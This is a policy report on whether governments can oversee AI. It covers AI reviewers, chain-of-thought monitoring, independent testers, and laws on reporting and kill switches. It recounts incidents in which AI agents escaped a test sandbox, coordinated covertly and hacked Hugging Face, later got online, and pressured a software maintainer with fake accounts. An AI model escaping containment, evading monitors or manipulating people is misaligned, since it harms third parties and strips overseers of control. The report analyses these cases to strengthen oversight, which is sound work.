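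What Article 14 requires depends largely on how regulators interpret the word "effectively". A lenient regulator could accept a stop button and an hour of training, while a strict one could read the word as forbidding any high-risk system that people cannot actually oversee. Under the strict reading, Article 14 would require the five conditions instead of assuming them.

Earlier policies had the same weakness. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 of them and concluded that people were generally unable to perform the oversight the policies required. Worse, the policies let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms did. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and then win approval in a democratic public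 review. His review predates AI agents, but the proposal suits them well. Under such a rule, before deploying its agents, the tax authority would have to plant harmful actions among real ones and count how many its reviewers caught.

### Less to read

The chain of thought, the text that many models write while working through a problem, is a promising source of information. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports that in July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The method works only if models write down the relevant reasoning.

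Advanced AI models may be getting harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that, in the AI Security Institute's tests of new models, many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. For example, overseers have less to read when a model can solve harder problems without writing out its working. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

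The institute still considers monitoring useful. Its May 2026 review, based on 25 expert interviews, concluded that existing methods largely work on today's systems. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three other things overseers can watch: a model's internal computations, its actions in the outside world, and its messages to other AI systems. The experts disagreed about whether watching actions would be enough to prevent harm. It would be enough to stop an agent from deleting the tax authority's records, since the command itself is suspicious. But if the agent freezes an account, overseers who see only that action can't tell whether it found a fraud or misread a date.

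Mills (2026) also observes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while they become harder to monitor. Suppose an old model took 100 harmful actions a day and monitors caught 90% of them, while a new model takes 20 and monitors catch 40%. The number of undetected harmful actions would rise from 10 to 12 a day. The government would also find it harder to confirm that the new model was safer, because a fall in detected harmful actions could mean either better behaviour or worse monitoring.

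### Overseeing human experts

Ministers, judges and company boards already oversee people who know far more than they do. A health minister cannot check an epidemiologist's equations, and a judge cannot redo an engineer's calculations. No modern government could function if overseers had to match the experts they oversee. This is a good reason to think people can control things they do not fully understand.

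Non-experts already oversee human experts, but not always successfully, which makes the comparison with AI less reassuring. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues in Just Security that in American national security, a shortage of staff and expertise hampers Congress, and courts largely defer to the president. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* argues that AI could make this worse by shifting power from an agency's lawyers to its engineers. AI mistakes can also multiply faster than those of human experts, who work one case at a time, because thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake in an afternoon.

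Lay oversight of experts, where it works, depends on supports that AI may not have. One is time, since a minister can ask for another week and an appeal court can reconsider a case months later. Governments can recreate this for AI by delaying the actions that are hardest to undo. If only 2,000 of the tax authority's million daily actions were hard to reverse, such as seizing money, eight or nine people could check every one before it took effect. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend adding deliberate points of friction, rotating overseers and keeping their skills in practice. Delay works less well in cyber defence, where an attack continues while people deliberate. Someone must also sort the actions correctly, or a harmful one will be classed as routine and take effect unchecked.

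Liability also supports oversight. An engineer who could lose a licence over a collapsed bridge has a reason to be careful even if nobody checks the drawings. A model has no licence or savings to lose, but the law can hold its developer and the organisation that uses it liable. That requires evidence of what the model did and why. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability. They list a 2026 incident in which agents made by Anthropic submitted a false tip to a real police department. A court can question a person who does this about their motives, but investigators of an AI agent depend on its records. A carelessly written law could make oversight worse if it let a company blame a reviewer who had two minutes to approve the action.

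Rival experts may be the most important support. A court hears witnesses from both sides, each with a reason to expose the other's errors, and the judge only has to follow the argument. The nearest AI equivalent is to have one model review another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers already do this routinely.

AI reviewers could help the tax authority catch many more harmful actions. Suppose one reads all million actions each day and flags 90% of the harmful ones, along with 0.5% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers would then receive about 5,100 flagged actions a day, roughly half as many as under random checking. If they still recognised 60% of the harmful actions they were sent, they would catch 54 a day instead of fewer than one.

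These gains depend on the AI reviewer making different errors from the agents it reviews. If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. If they have learned the same blind spots from similar training data, as many as 10% could. A government can ask a competing developer to supply the reviewer, which gives the supplier a reason to check thoroughly, but competitors may still train their models on much the same text.

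People also have to check the AI reviewer. When AISI used one to look for cheating by models, its staff compared the results with cases people had found by hand. They still treated the count as a minimum, since the reviewer might have missed some. This comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both people and the AI reviewer overlook. To find those, the tax authority would need evidence from outside the system, such as complaints from taxpayers whose accounts it had frozen.

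Random human checks would still be a worthwhile safeguard against the AI reviewer's failures. If the reviewer missed ten harmful actions a day, people who checked 1% of all actions and recognised 60% of the harmful ones they saw would have about an 84% chance of finding at least one of the missed actions within a month. If they recognised only 10%, the chance would be about 26%.

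## Whether governments can judge AI without relying on its developers

A tax authority that oversees its own AI agents can look up what they did and hear from the taxpayers they harmed. Officials have much less evidence when they want to know whether an unreleased model could help someone cause a blackout across a city. The developer has the model and the early test results, employs most of the people who understand them, and loses money if the answer delays the release. In the European exercises, officials relied on the developer's account because they lacked their own experts.

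### What independent judgement requires

To judge a model, a government needs access to it before release, while there is still time to fix a fault or warn the people at risk. Testers also need a version without safeguards. If they ask the public version to attack a computer network and it refuses, they cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards blocked the answer, and attackers may find a way round those safeguards. For most leading models, only the developer can supply a version without them.

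The testers must also know the subject they are testing. Someone who has never broken into a network will struggle to build a realistic one for a model to attack. Testers need computing power as well, because an agent may work for hours on one attempt and a reliable result takes many attempts. If the developer provides the computing power, it can limit how much the testers find out.

A test is valid if it measures the danger it is supposed to measure. A biology exam measures what a model knows, but not whether a novice could use the model to grow a virus in a laboratory. A model that completes a dangerous task is capable of it, but a capable model can also fail because its testers gave it poor tools or badly written instructions.

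Finally, testers need the right to publish. Suppose an institute tests ten models, developers can block any report, and seven reassuring reports appear. Readers cannot tell whether the other three models failed, so they learn little about the group as a whole. A developer may be justified in briefly delaying a report that describes an unrepaired weakness, but not in blocking it.

### Four public bodies

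Britain's AI Security Institute probably comes closest to having all of this. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him how fast AI was advancing. He recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace surprised even them. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government announced a further £120 million in October 2026 for the institute, which it calls the best-funded of its kind in the world. But the institute has no legal power to delay a launch, and developers choose whether to give it their models.

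The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works on technical standards, including some for AI agents. The American government also depends on developers' consent for testing, because the June 2026 executive order only asks them to submit their strongest models. But it has much more leverage than Britain because most leading developers are American.

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal position of the four. The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It lets the office demand information from them and, if that is not enough, test a model itself. Using these powers well takes expertise that Europe may lack. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found that European institutions had only a limited ability to monitor the most advanced AI. They also found that little of the top AI talent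 works in Europe and that the continent hosts 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. They concluded that Europe is not adequately prepared for AGI, a judgement based on about 300 English-language sources in a review that ended in November 2025.

One Chinese counterpart is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which publishes its own set of safety tests, called ForesightSafety Bench. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries issue binding rules on AI services. China's ability to judge a model independently therefore depends on how well the ministries use the researchers' work, as well as on the institute itself.

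Budgets and staff numbers do not show which of these bodies is the most independent, because even a well-funded institute needs someone to give it access to a model, and a legal right to inspect models is of little use to an office that cannot design the tests.

### What independent testing has found

The British institute's cyber tests are the best evidence that a government can develop real skill. OpenAI supplied the models for the GPT-6 tests that the institute reported in December 2026, but the institute could judge the results itself because it had its own test network and records of how earlier models had done.

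The institute's findings can also reach the public quickly. On 15 April, two British ministers warned business leaders that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses that once took rare expertise to find (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). They passed on the institute's finding that Anthropic's Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model (Wiggin, *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*). Without the institute, ministers would have had to decide whether to believe a company's description of its own product.

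Developers also benefit from the institute's testing. In a written answer in March 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that it had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This free expert help gives companies a reason to cooperate even though no law requires them to.

Good tests for some dangers do not protect against others. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister replied that the law already made some of those images illegal. A ministerial letter from 2025, *Letter AI Security Institute*, limits the institute to the most serious risks, especially those to national security. This is a sensible use of scarce experts,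 but it means that the institute's testing does not guarantee that a model is safe in general.

Governments can examine open-weight models without the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government with no access to closed models could therefore get a rough idea of their abilities by testing open ones, but its estimate would be months out of date. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the best closed models would by then be able to complete tasks about two to four times as long as the open models could.

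### Access on other people's terms

The British institute can easily lose access to new models. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from it, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The government responded that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

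Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 12 October, Narayan, now AI minister, could say that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

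Access survived the dispute, which suggests that voluntary cooperation is more durable than critics fear. But the institute now appears to need the goodwill of another government as well as the companies. Developers also have the least reason to wait for an outside test when a rival is about to release a better model or when they expect a bad result, which is when the public most needs the test.

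Even a completed test may not change a developer's decision, though it can still give the country a useful warning. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate that June about two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which the institute had tested before their release. One peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this, and replied that the government had used the findings to advise companies and regulators on how to protect themselves.

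The same debate showed that governments depend on developers for access to models as well as for information about them. The American government had just forced Anthropic to cut off Mythos and Fable, giving it less than 90 minutes' notice, according to one peer. Any hospital or ministry that had built a service on those models would have had to replace them just as fast. Suppliers can also impose conditions. In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic disputed which uses of its models the company could rule out.

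Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, proposed that Britain train its own model for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. The model would be a fallback if foreign suppliers withdrew, and the people who built it would learn skills that testers need. Britain would still need access to the strongest foreign models to find out what they can do.

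Some new British projects increase the government's dependence on AI developers. The Treasury is putting £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The conflict of interest is limited because judging those companies is not the laboratory's main job. But its scientists may find it hard to change suppliers, and ministers may be more reluctant to confront companies that support so much of the laboratory's work.

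### What readiness indices measure

The British institute is only one body in one country. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes a much wider view. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from the Beijing institute led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Using public documents up to the end of August 2026, they assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas:

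- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- monitoring, early warning and response
- accountability, including for agents and open-weight models
- international coordination and capacity building.

Each indicator has five tiers, and countries in the top two count as having "relatively stable arrangements". Sixteen countries had them for setting and updating standards, but only five had them for reducing risks and controlling how people deploy AI systems. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, the indicator closest to the British institute's work.

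The gap between 16 and five comes partly from the definitions. A country can reach the second tier on standards by adopting an international standard, sitting on an international committee and publishing a plan for more standards. To reach the same tier on deployment, its authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country that had the power to do this but no reason to use it would not qualify. The comparison is still useful, because publishing a standard is much easier than stopping a product, but it does not show that 19 countries could not act.

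The indicator for testing has the opposite weakness, because it counts results from any domestic institution, including the safety documents that companies publish about their own models. A country could therefore score well if its developers tested their own products thoroughly, even if its government had no testers. The assessment was not meant to measure independence from developers, and several developers, including Alibaba and Tencent, contributed to it.

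The researchers warn against treating their results as a ranking or a judgement of any country's capacity. They give no overall scores, and they point out that an arrangement may exist even if they found no document for it. They also exclude military AI, so a country could do well on all 22 indicators and still have no safe procedure for using AI in nuclear warning.

### Expertise among the people who decide

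A specialist body is useful only if the officials who receive its findings understand them, and surveys of public servants may give some indication of whether they do. Apolitical (2026), a learning platform for governments, surveyed nearly 5,000 public servants in 26 countries during 2025. Of these, 76% said they used generative AI. Only 26% of those who design or deliver AI systems for government said they were familiar with frameworks for ethical AI, and 41% of leaders said their organisations had a plan for buying AI.

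These people chose to take part. Apolitical's *How ARC can help your work in government* describes the survey as a free, anonymous self-assessment with yes-or-no questions that takes about six minutes. People who already use AI are more likely to be interested in taking it. If only 40% of public servants used AI, and 5% of users but only 1% of non-users took the assessment, 20 users and six non-users would respond out of every 1,000 public servants. The survey would then put AI use at 77%. Apolitical also encourages people to repeat the assessment, so some may appear in the data more than once.

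A separate survey suggests that the figure for AI use may still be about right. Public First, a research company, questioned 3,335 public sector workers in ten countries, about 300 in each. More than 70% used AI, but only 18% thought their governments were using it effectively (ITIF's *Over 70 Percent of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026)). Google sponsored this survey, and Google's charity supports Apolitical's programme, so neither survey is fully independent of the AI industry.

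Neither survey measures whether officials can judge whether a model is dangerous. An official who writes letters with a chatbot every day may not understand the results of a cyber test. Training has a similar gap. In the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, 32 of 36 countries report some training to support AI in government, but only 13 offer any on using AI in policymaking, which is different from training people to make policy about AI.

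Britain has tried to bring its AI experts closer to its leaders. In July 2026 the government said the AI Security Institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. In September it appointed Jade Leung as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

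The new arrangement seems to work, at least at the top of government, where the prime minister received a second opinion that did not come from a company. On 28 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to him the next day, and on 30 November he quoted its letter to a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham repeated the uncertainty along with the warning, and his office published the letter.

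Parliament has had a harder time. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for anyone to confirm the request. Speakers in the Lords debate disagreed about whether the American order had cut off Mythos and Fable for foreigners or for everyone. If expertise reaches only ministers, the parliamentarians who are supposed to hold them to account have to take their word for what the experts found. Moving the institute closer to the prime minister could make this worse, because a testing body needs to be free to publish findings that embarrass the government as well as developers.

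A better survey would test understanding directly. Researchers could give ministers, members of parliament and senior officials a one-page report stating that a model with its safeguards disabled had broken into a simulated network on every attempt, then ask what they conclude from it. A respondent who understood the report would not conclude that any member of the public can now do the same, because the safeguards were disabled. Nor would they conclude that the safeguards make the public version safe, because the test did not examine whether anyone could get round them.

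## Legal power to be told of an incident and to stop a system

Even a government with excellent AI experts can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard about, or stop a system it has no legal authority over. It needs three kinds of legal power. A duty to report requires a company to tell the government about certain events by a deadline. A power to investigate lets officials demand documents, question staff and inspect systems without the company's consent. A power to halt lets them order a company to stop training, testing or running a model. If a government can't investigate, it has to take companies' reports on trust, and if it doesn't receive reports either, it may not know when to order a halt.

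In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This incident is the best real case for judging these powers, because people outside OpenAI learned of the danger late and a little at a time.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never planned to release. They ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents were also meant to be isolated from each other, but METR (2026), which investigated with the research group Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and that 700 had gone on to take part in the attack.

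OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. In late May an internal team saw signs that agents were leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the agents' improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 4 July the agents had taken control of an internal service and overloaded it until it failed. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't realise what the message board meant. By then OpenAI had told JFrog, which makes the service's software, about a flaw the agents had exploited. But no law clearly required OpenAI to tell the government anything, and no one outside OpenAI could have ordered a stop.

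On 8 July agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had already gone to law enforcement but did not yet know which AI model was responsible. OpenAI was running the agents without knowing about the attack, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. The police could not have demanded a stop because they did not know whom to ask.

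A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and OpenAI and Hugging Face realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July about what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". On 23 July the White House was monitoring the situation (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

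By then people knew who was responsible but little else. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI intended to explain more but had given no timetable. OpenAI published its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. In it, the company admitted that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. It estimated that the monitoring it had since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

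A government power to stop a system would have made little difference in July. Before 19 July no official knew there was anything to stop, and afterwards OpenAI was already stopping it. The power would have mattered if OpenAI had refused, or if officials had learned about the June warning and taken it more seriously than the on-call staff did.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and announced new security measures on 18 August. On 20 September, another agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through, and that an employee saw the alert within another three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and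 staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's August rules gave responders 30 minutes to either show that a severe alert was false or pause the activity. If this alert counted as severe, the company exceeded its limit by about two hours.

OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September and paused the training of its most advanced models for a second time. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had by then acknowledged dozens of other incidents since July, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. This time the company detected the problem almost at once, so the weakness was in stopping the agent.

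### Why the law did not require disclosure

Booth (2026) found in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose the July breach. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to report critical safety incidents. Booth summarises their threshold as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage.

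SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model and tampering with or theft of its parameters count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, to which the figures of 50 people and $1 billion apply. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out that behaviour are exempt.

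Somebody could argue that the fourth category fitted the July breach, because the agents got round OpenAI's controls and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A lawyer for the company could reply that exploiting a software flaw is not deceiving the developer, or that stealing test answers does not make a billion-dollar disaster more likely. The developer makes this judgement first, and has an incentive to prefer the reading that requires no report. Even a compulsory report would have gone confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the public might have learned nothing.

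New York's final law is similar, but its duties do not begin until January 2027. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored it, wrote in a public post to Booth's readers that the legislature's original version would have covered the breach, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. Under the original version, a failure of a model's controls could count as an incident if it gave evidence of increased risk, even if no harm had yet occurred.

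The European Union has a lower threshold for harm. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to one death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The July agents read some private data, which might count as such a breach. Developers can also sign a code of practice under which they report serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act covers models on the European market, so it is less clear that it applied to a research model nobody could buy. The European Commission also could not enforce these duties until 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

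Congress is considering a federal duty too. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, names several triggers, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists. The four regimes compare as follows:

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline after discovery | Would it have covered the July breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen models, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably not |
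| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours | No, not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | One death, other serious harm, or a serious cyber breach | Without undue delay; five days for a cyber breach under the code | Arguably |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Ten deaths, $100 million in damage, resisting shutdown, hiding from monitors, or loss of control | 15 days | No, because it exempts structured testing |

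The event that starts a reporting deadline matters much more than the deadline's length. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July and told the public a day later, faster than any of these rules would have required, so shorter deadlines would not have helped. If the deadline had run from the alert of 27 June, a report would have been due by 30 June under a 72-hour rule and by 2 July under a five-day rule, both before the attack. Under a 15-day rule, it would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

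A lower threshold for reporting would produce more reports, many about agents that did no harm. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, according to California's complaint against the company. A small office could read 80 reports, but it would struggle if every developer reported every blocked attempt to reach a website. The burden would stay manageable if developers filed short reports of near misses and wrote longer ones only when officials asked.

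"Loss of control" is a poor trigger by itself because lawyers use it in at least three ways. SB 53 covers it only when somebody is hurt. The Kill Switch bill covers it even without an injury, but not during a test. California's complaint applies the term to test incidents that apparently hurt nobody. Scientific definitions also lead to different conclusions about the OpenAI case. OpenAI had lost control by early July if the term means being unable to steer the agents. But it may never have lost control if the term requires that there be no clear path to regaining it, since staff ended the attack soon after they noticed it.

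A legislature could avoid the argument by requiring developers to report specific events, such as an agent entering another organisation's computers without permission, crossing a network boundary its developer set, or continuing to run after an order to stop. An engineer could check the logs for these events without first forecasting a catastrophe. The requirement to report boundary crossings would have covered the events of May, July and September.

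### Investigating after the event

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served it with a subpoena (a legal demand for information) on 30 September, and sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged 80-odd incidents to investigators but had made only 27 public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

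These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the suit's account. Its spokesperson said that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has shared information with Bonta's office and published independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if OpenAI is right, the state was still trying to establish the number of incidents four months after the breach. The state can use a subpoena to find out what a company concealed, but the process is too slow to help during an attack.

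Bonta is using laws that long predate advanced AI. He accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights the whole community shares. The penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. If a court counted 80 violations, one for each incident, the total would be only $400,000. The court might count differently, and Bonta also wants it to make OpenAI surrender profits and change its practices. Orders to change its practices would be a kind of power to stop a system, but a judge grants them only after hearing both sides.

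Ordinary criminal law fits the breach less well. Bores called it a crime, but the main American law on computer hacking punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission. OpenAI says nobody there intended the attack, and prosecutors cannot charge a model because it is not a person.

METR and Redwood Research investigated faster than California, but they could investigate only because OpenAI let them. METR thanked OpenAI for its "willingness to share broader datasets" and believed this greatly strengthened the report. A company with something worse to hide could refuse, so a government that wants investigations like METR's after every serious incident would need a law giving investigators access to the records.

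Governments' own testers can also cause incidents. In a test that July, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), reports that no harm resulted. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests.

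Nearly all the reporting duties described above fall on developers. If a public body is running the model for a test, it alone may know about an incident, and the ministers responsible for it are the same ones who would investigate a company. The institute published its findings, but a law could require public testers to report to an independent body on the same terms as companies.

### Who can order a stop

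So far, companies have done nearly all the stopping themselves. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some advanced training over fears of rogue agents. In August, OpenAI judged that its unreleased model Astra posed a "Critical" cyber risk, though it says Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) explains that the company's internal policy had committed it to pause development once a model reached that level.

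In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable release when no law requires it to. It is weaker evidence that governments can rely on such decisions, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and could change the standard before the next model.

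Governments already have some powers to stop AI systems, mainly by controlling access to models. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, the order that cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June showed how quickly the government can act on national security grounds. An older American communications law lets the president close communications facilities during war or the threat of war, but it is unclear whether the law covers a data centre running AI agents. None of these powers was designed to stop a company's internal test, and Booth reports that no law governs the security of models that companies use only internally.

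The AI Kill Switch Act would create a more direct power to stop a system. It would require large developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu wants the bill passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027, but it was still in committee at the end of November.

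The bill would not have applied to the breach its sponsors cite in support of it. It covers a system only if the company offers that system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which excludes the research model and perhaps any model in its first year on sale. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that a test had gone wrong, so the gap may be due to timing.

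Whatever its cause, the exemption is backwards, because officials should need less evidence to stop an internal test than to stop a service that hospitals and banks rely on. Suppose officials think a misbehaving model has a 2% chance each day of doing $100 million in damage, an expected loss of $2 million a day. Pausing an internal test might cost $500,000 a day, so a pause is worthwhile. Switching off a public service worth $50 million a day to its users would be worthwhile only if the daily chance of damage were above 50%.

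Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism but let them keep control of it. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in September. That month, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

Some critics doubt that a legal power to stop AI systems makes technical sense. Bill Gates told NBC News that AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The July breach partly supports him, since OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what they were doing. Stan, drawing on Bloomberg, cites experts who say that large models run in data centres around the world, that these centres are built to keep working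 when parts of them fail, and that the developer may not control all of them. An order also could not recall an open-weight model.

Speed also limits what a government order can do. The September run continued for two and a half hours after the alert, even though the people who could stop it worked for the company that owned it. A cabinet secretary who has to consult two other officials would rarely be quicker. The first stop therefore has to be automatic or come from the developer's own staff. A government order is most useful against a developer that refuses to act or wants to restart too soon.

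### The danger of the power itself

A government that can switch off an AI system can also misuse that power. It could shut down a service that its critics rely on, help a favoured company by halting a competitor, or threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated argument. The American defence department's dispute with Anthropic makes such a threat easy to imagine. Even an order given in good faith can do serious harm, as it could have done to users of Mythos and Fable.

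Enforcement could also bring surveillance. To stop an agent that has moved to rented computers, someone has to know what is running on those computers and for whom. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, and monitoring them in real time. Its sponsors want organisations to be able to find and stop intruders. But people use agents to read their email, manage their money and ask about their health, so a government that could watch every agent would learn a lot about the people using them. It might be reluctant to give up that ability after an emergency.

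Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains some safeguards. The secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The bill also lists measures short of a full shutdown, such as suspending a system or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version, and mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. These lesser measures would limit the harm from an honest mistake. The consultation would do less to prevent abuse, because all three officials serve the same president.

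Independent checks would be more convincing. A law could require each order to name one system, state the evidence against it, and expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. The company could challenge the order immediately, and the government would have to publish its reasons once the danger had passed. Cloud companies could keep records of who rents large amounts of computing power and release those records only under a warrant, so that no agency would need to watch ordinary users' AI agents.

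Judges would need technical advice to review such an order in three days, and most people qualified to give that advice work for developers. A company could also use the appeal to delay a shutdown. The law could prevent this by keeping the order in force during the appeal, and could compensate the company if it won. This would put the public's safety first, but some systems would be wrongly shut down for up to three days.

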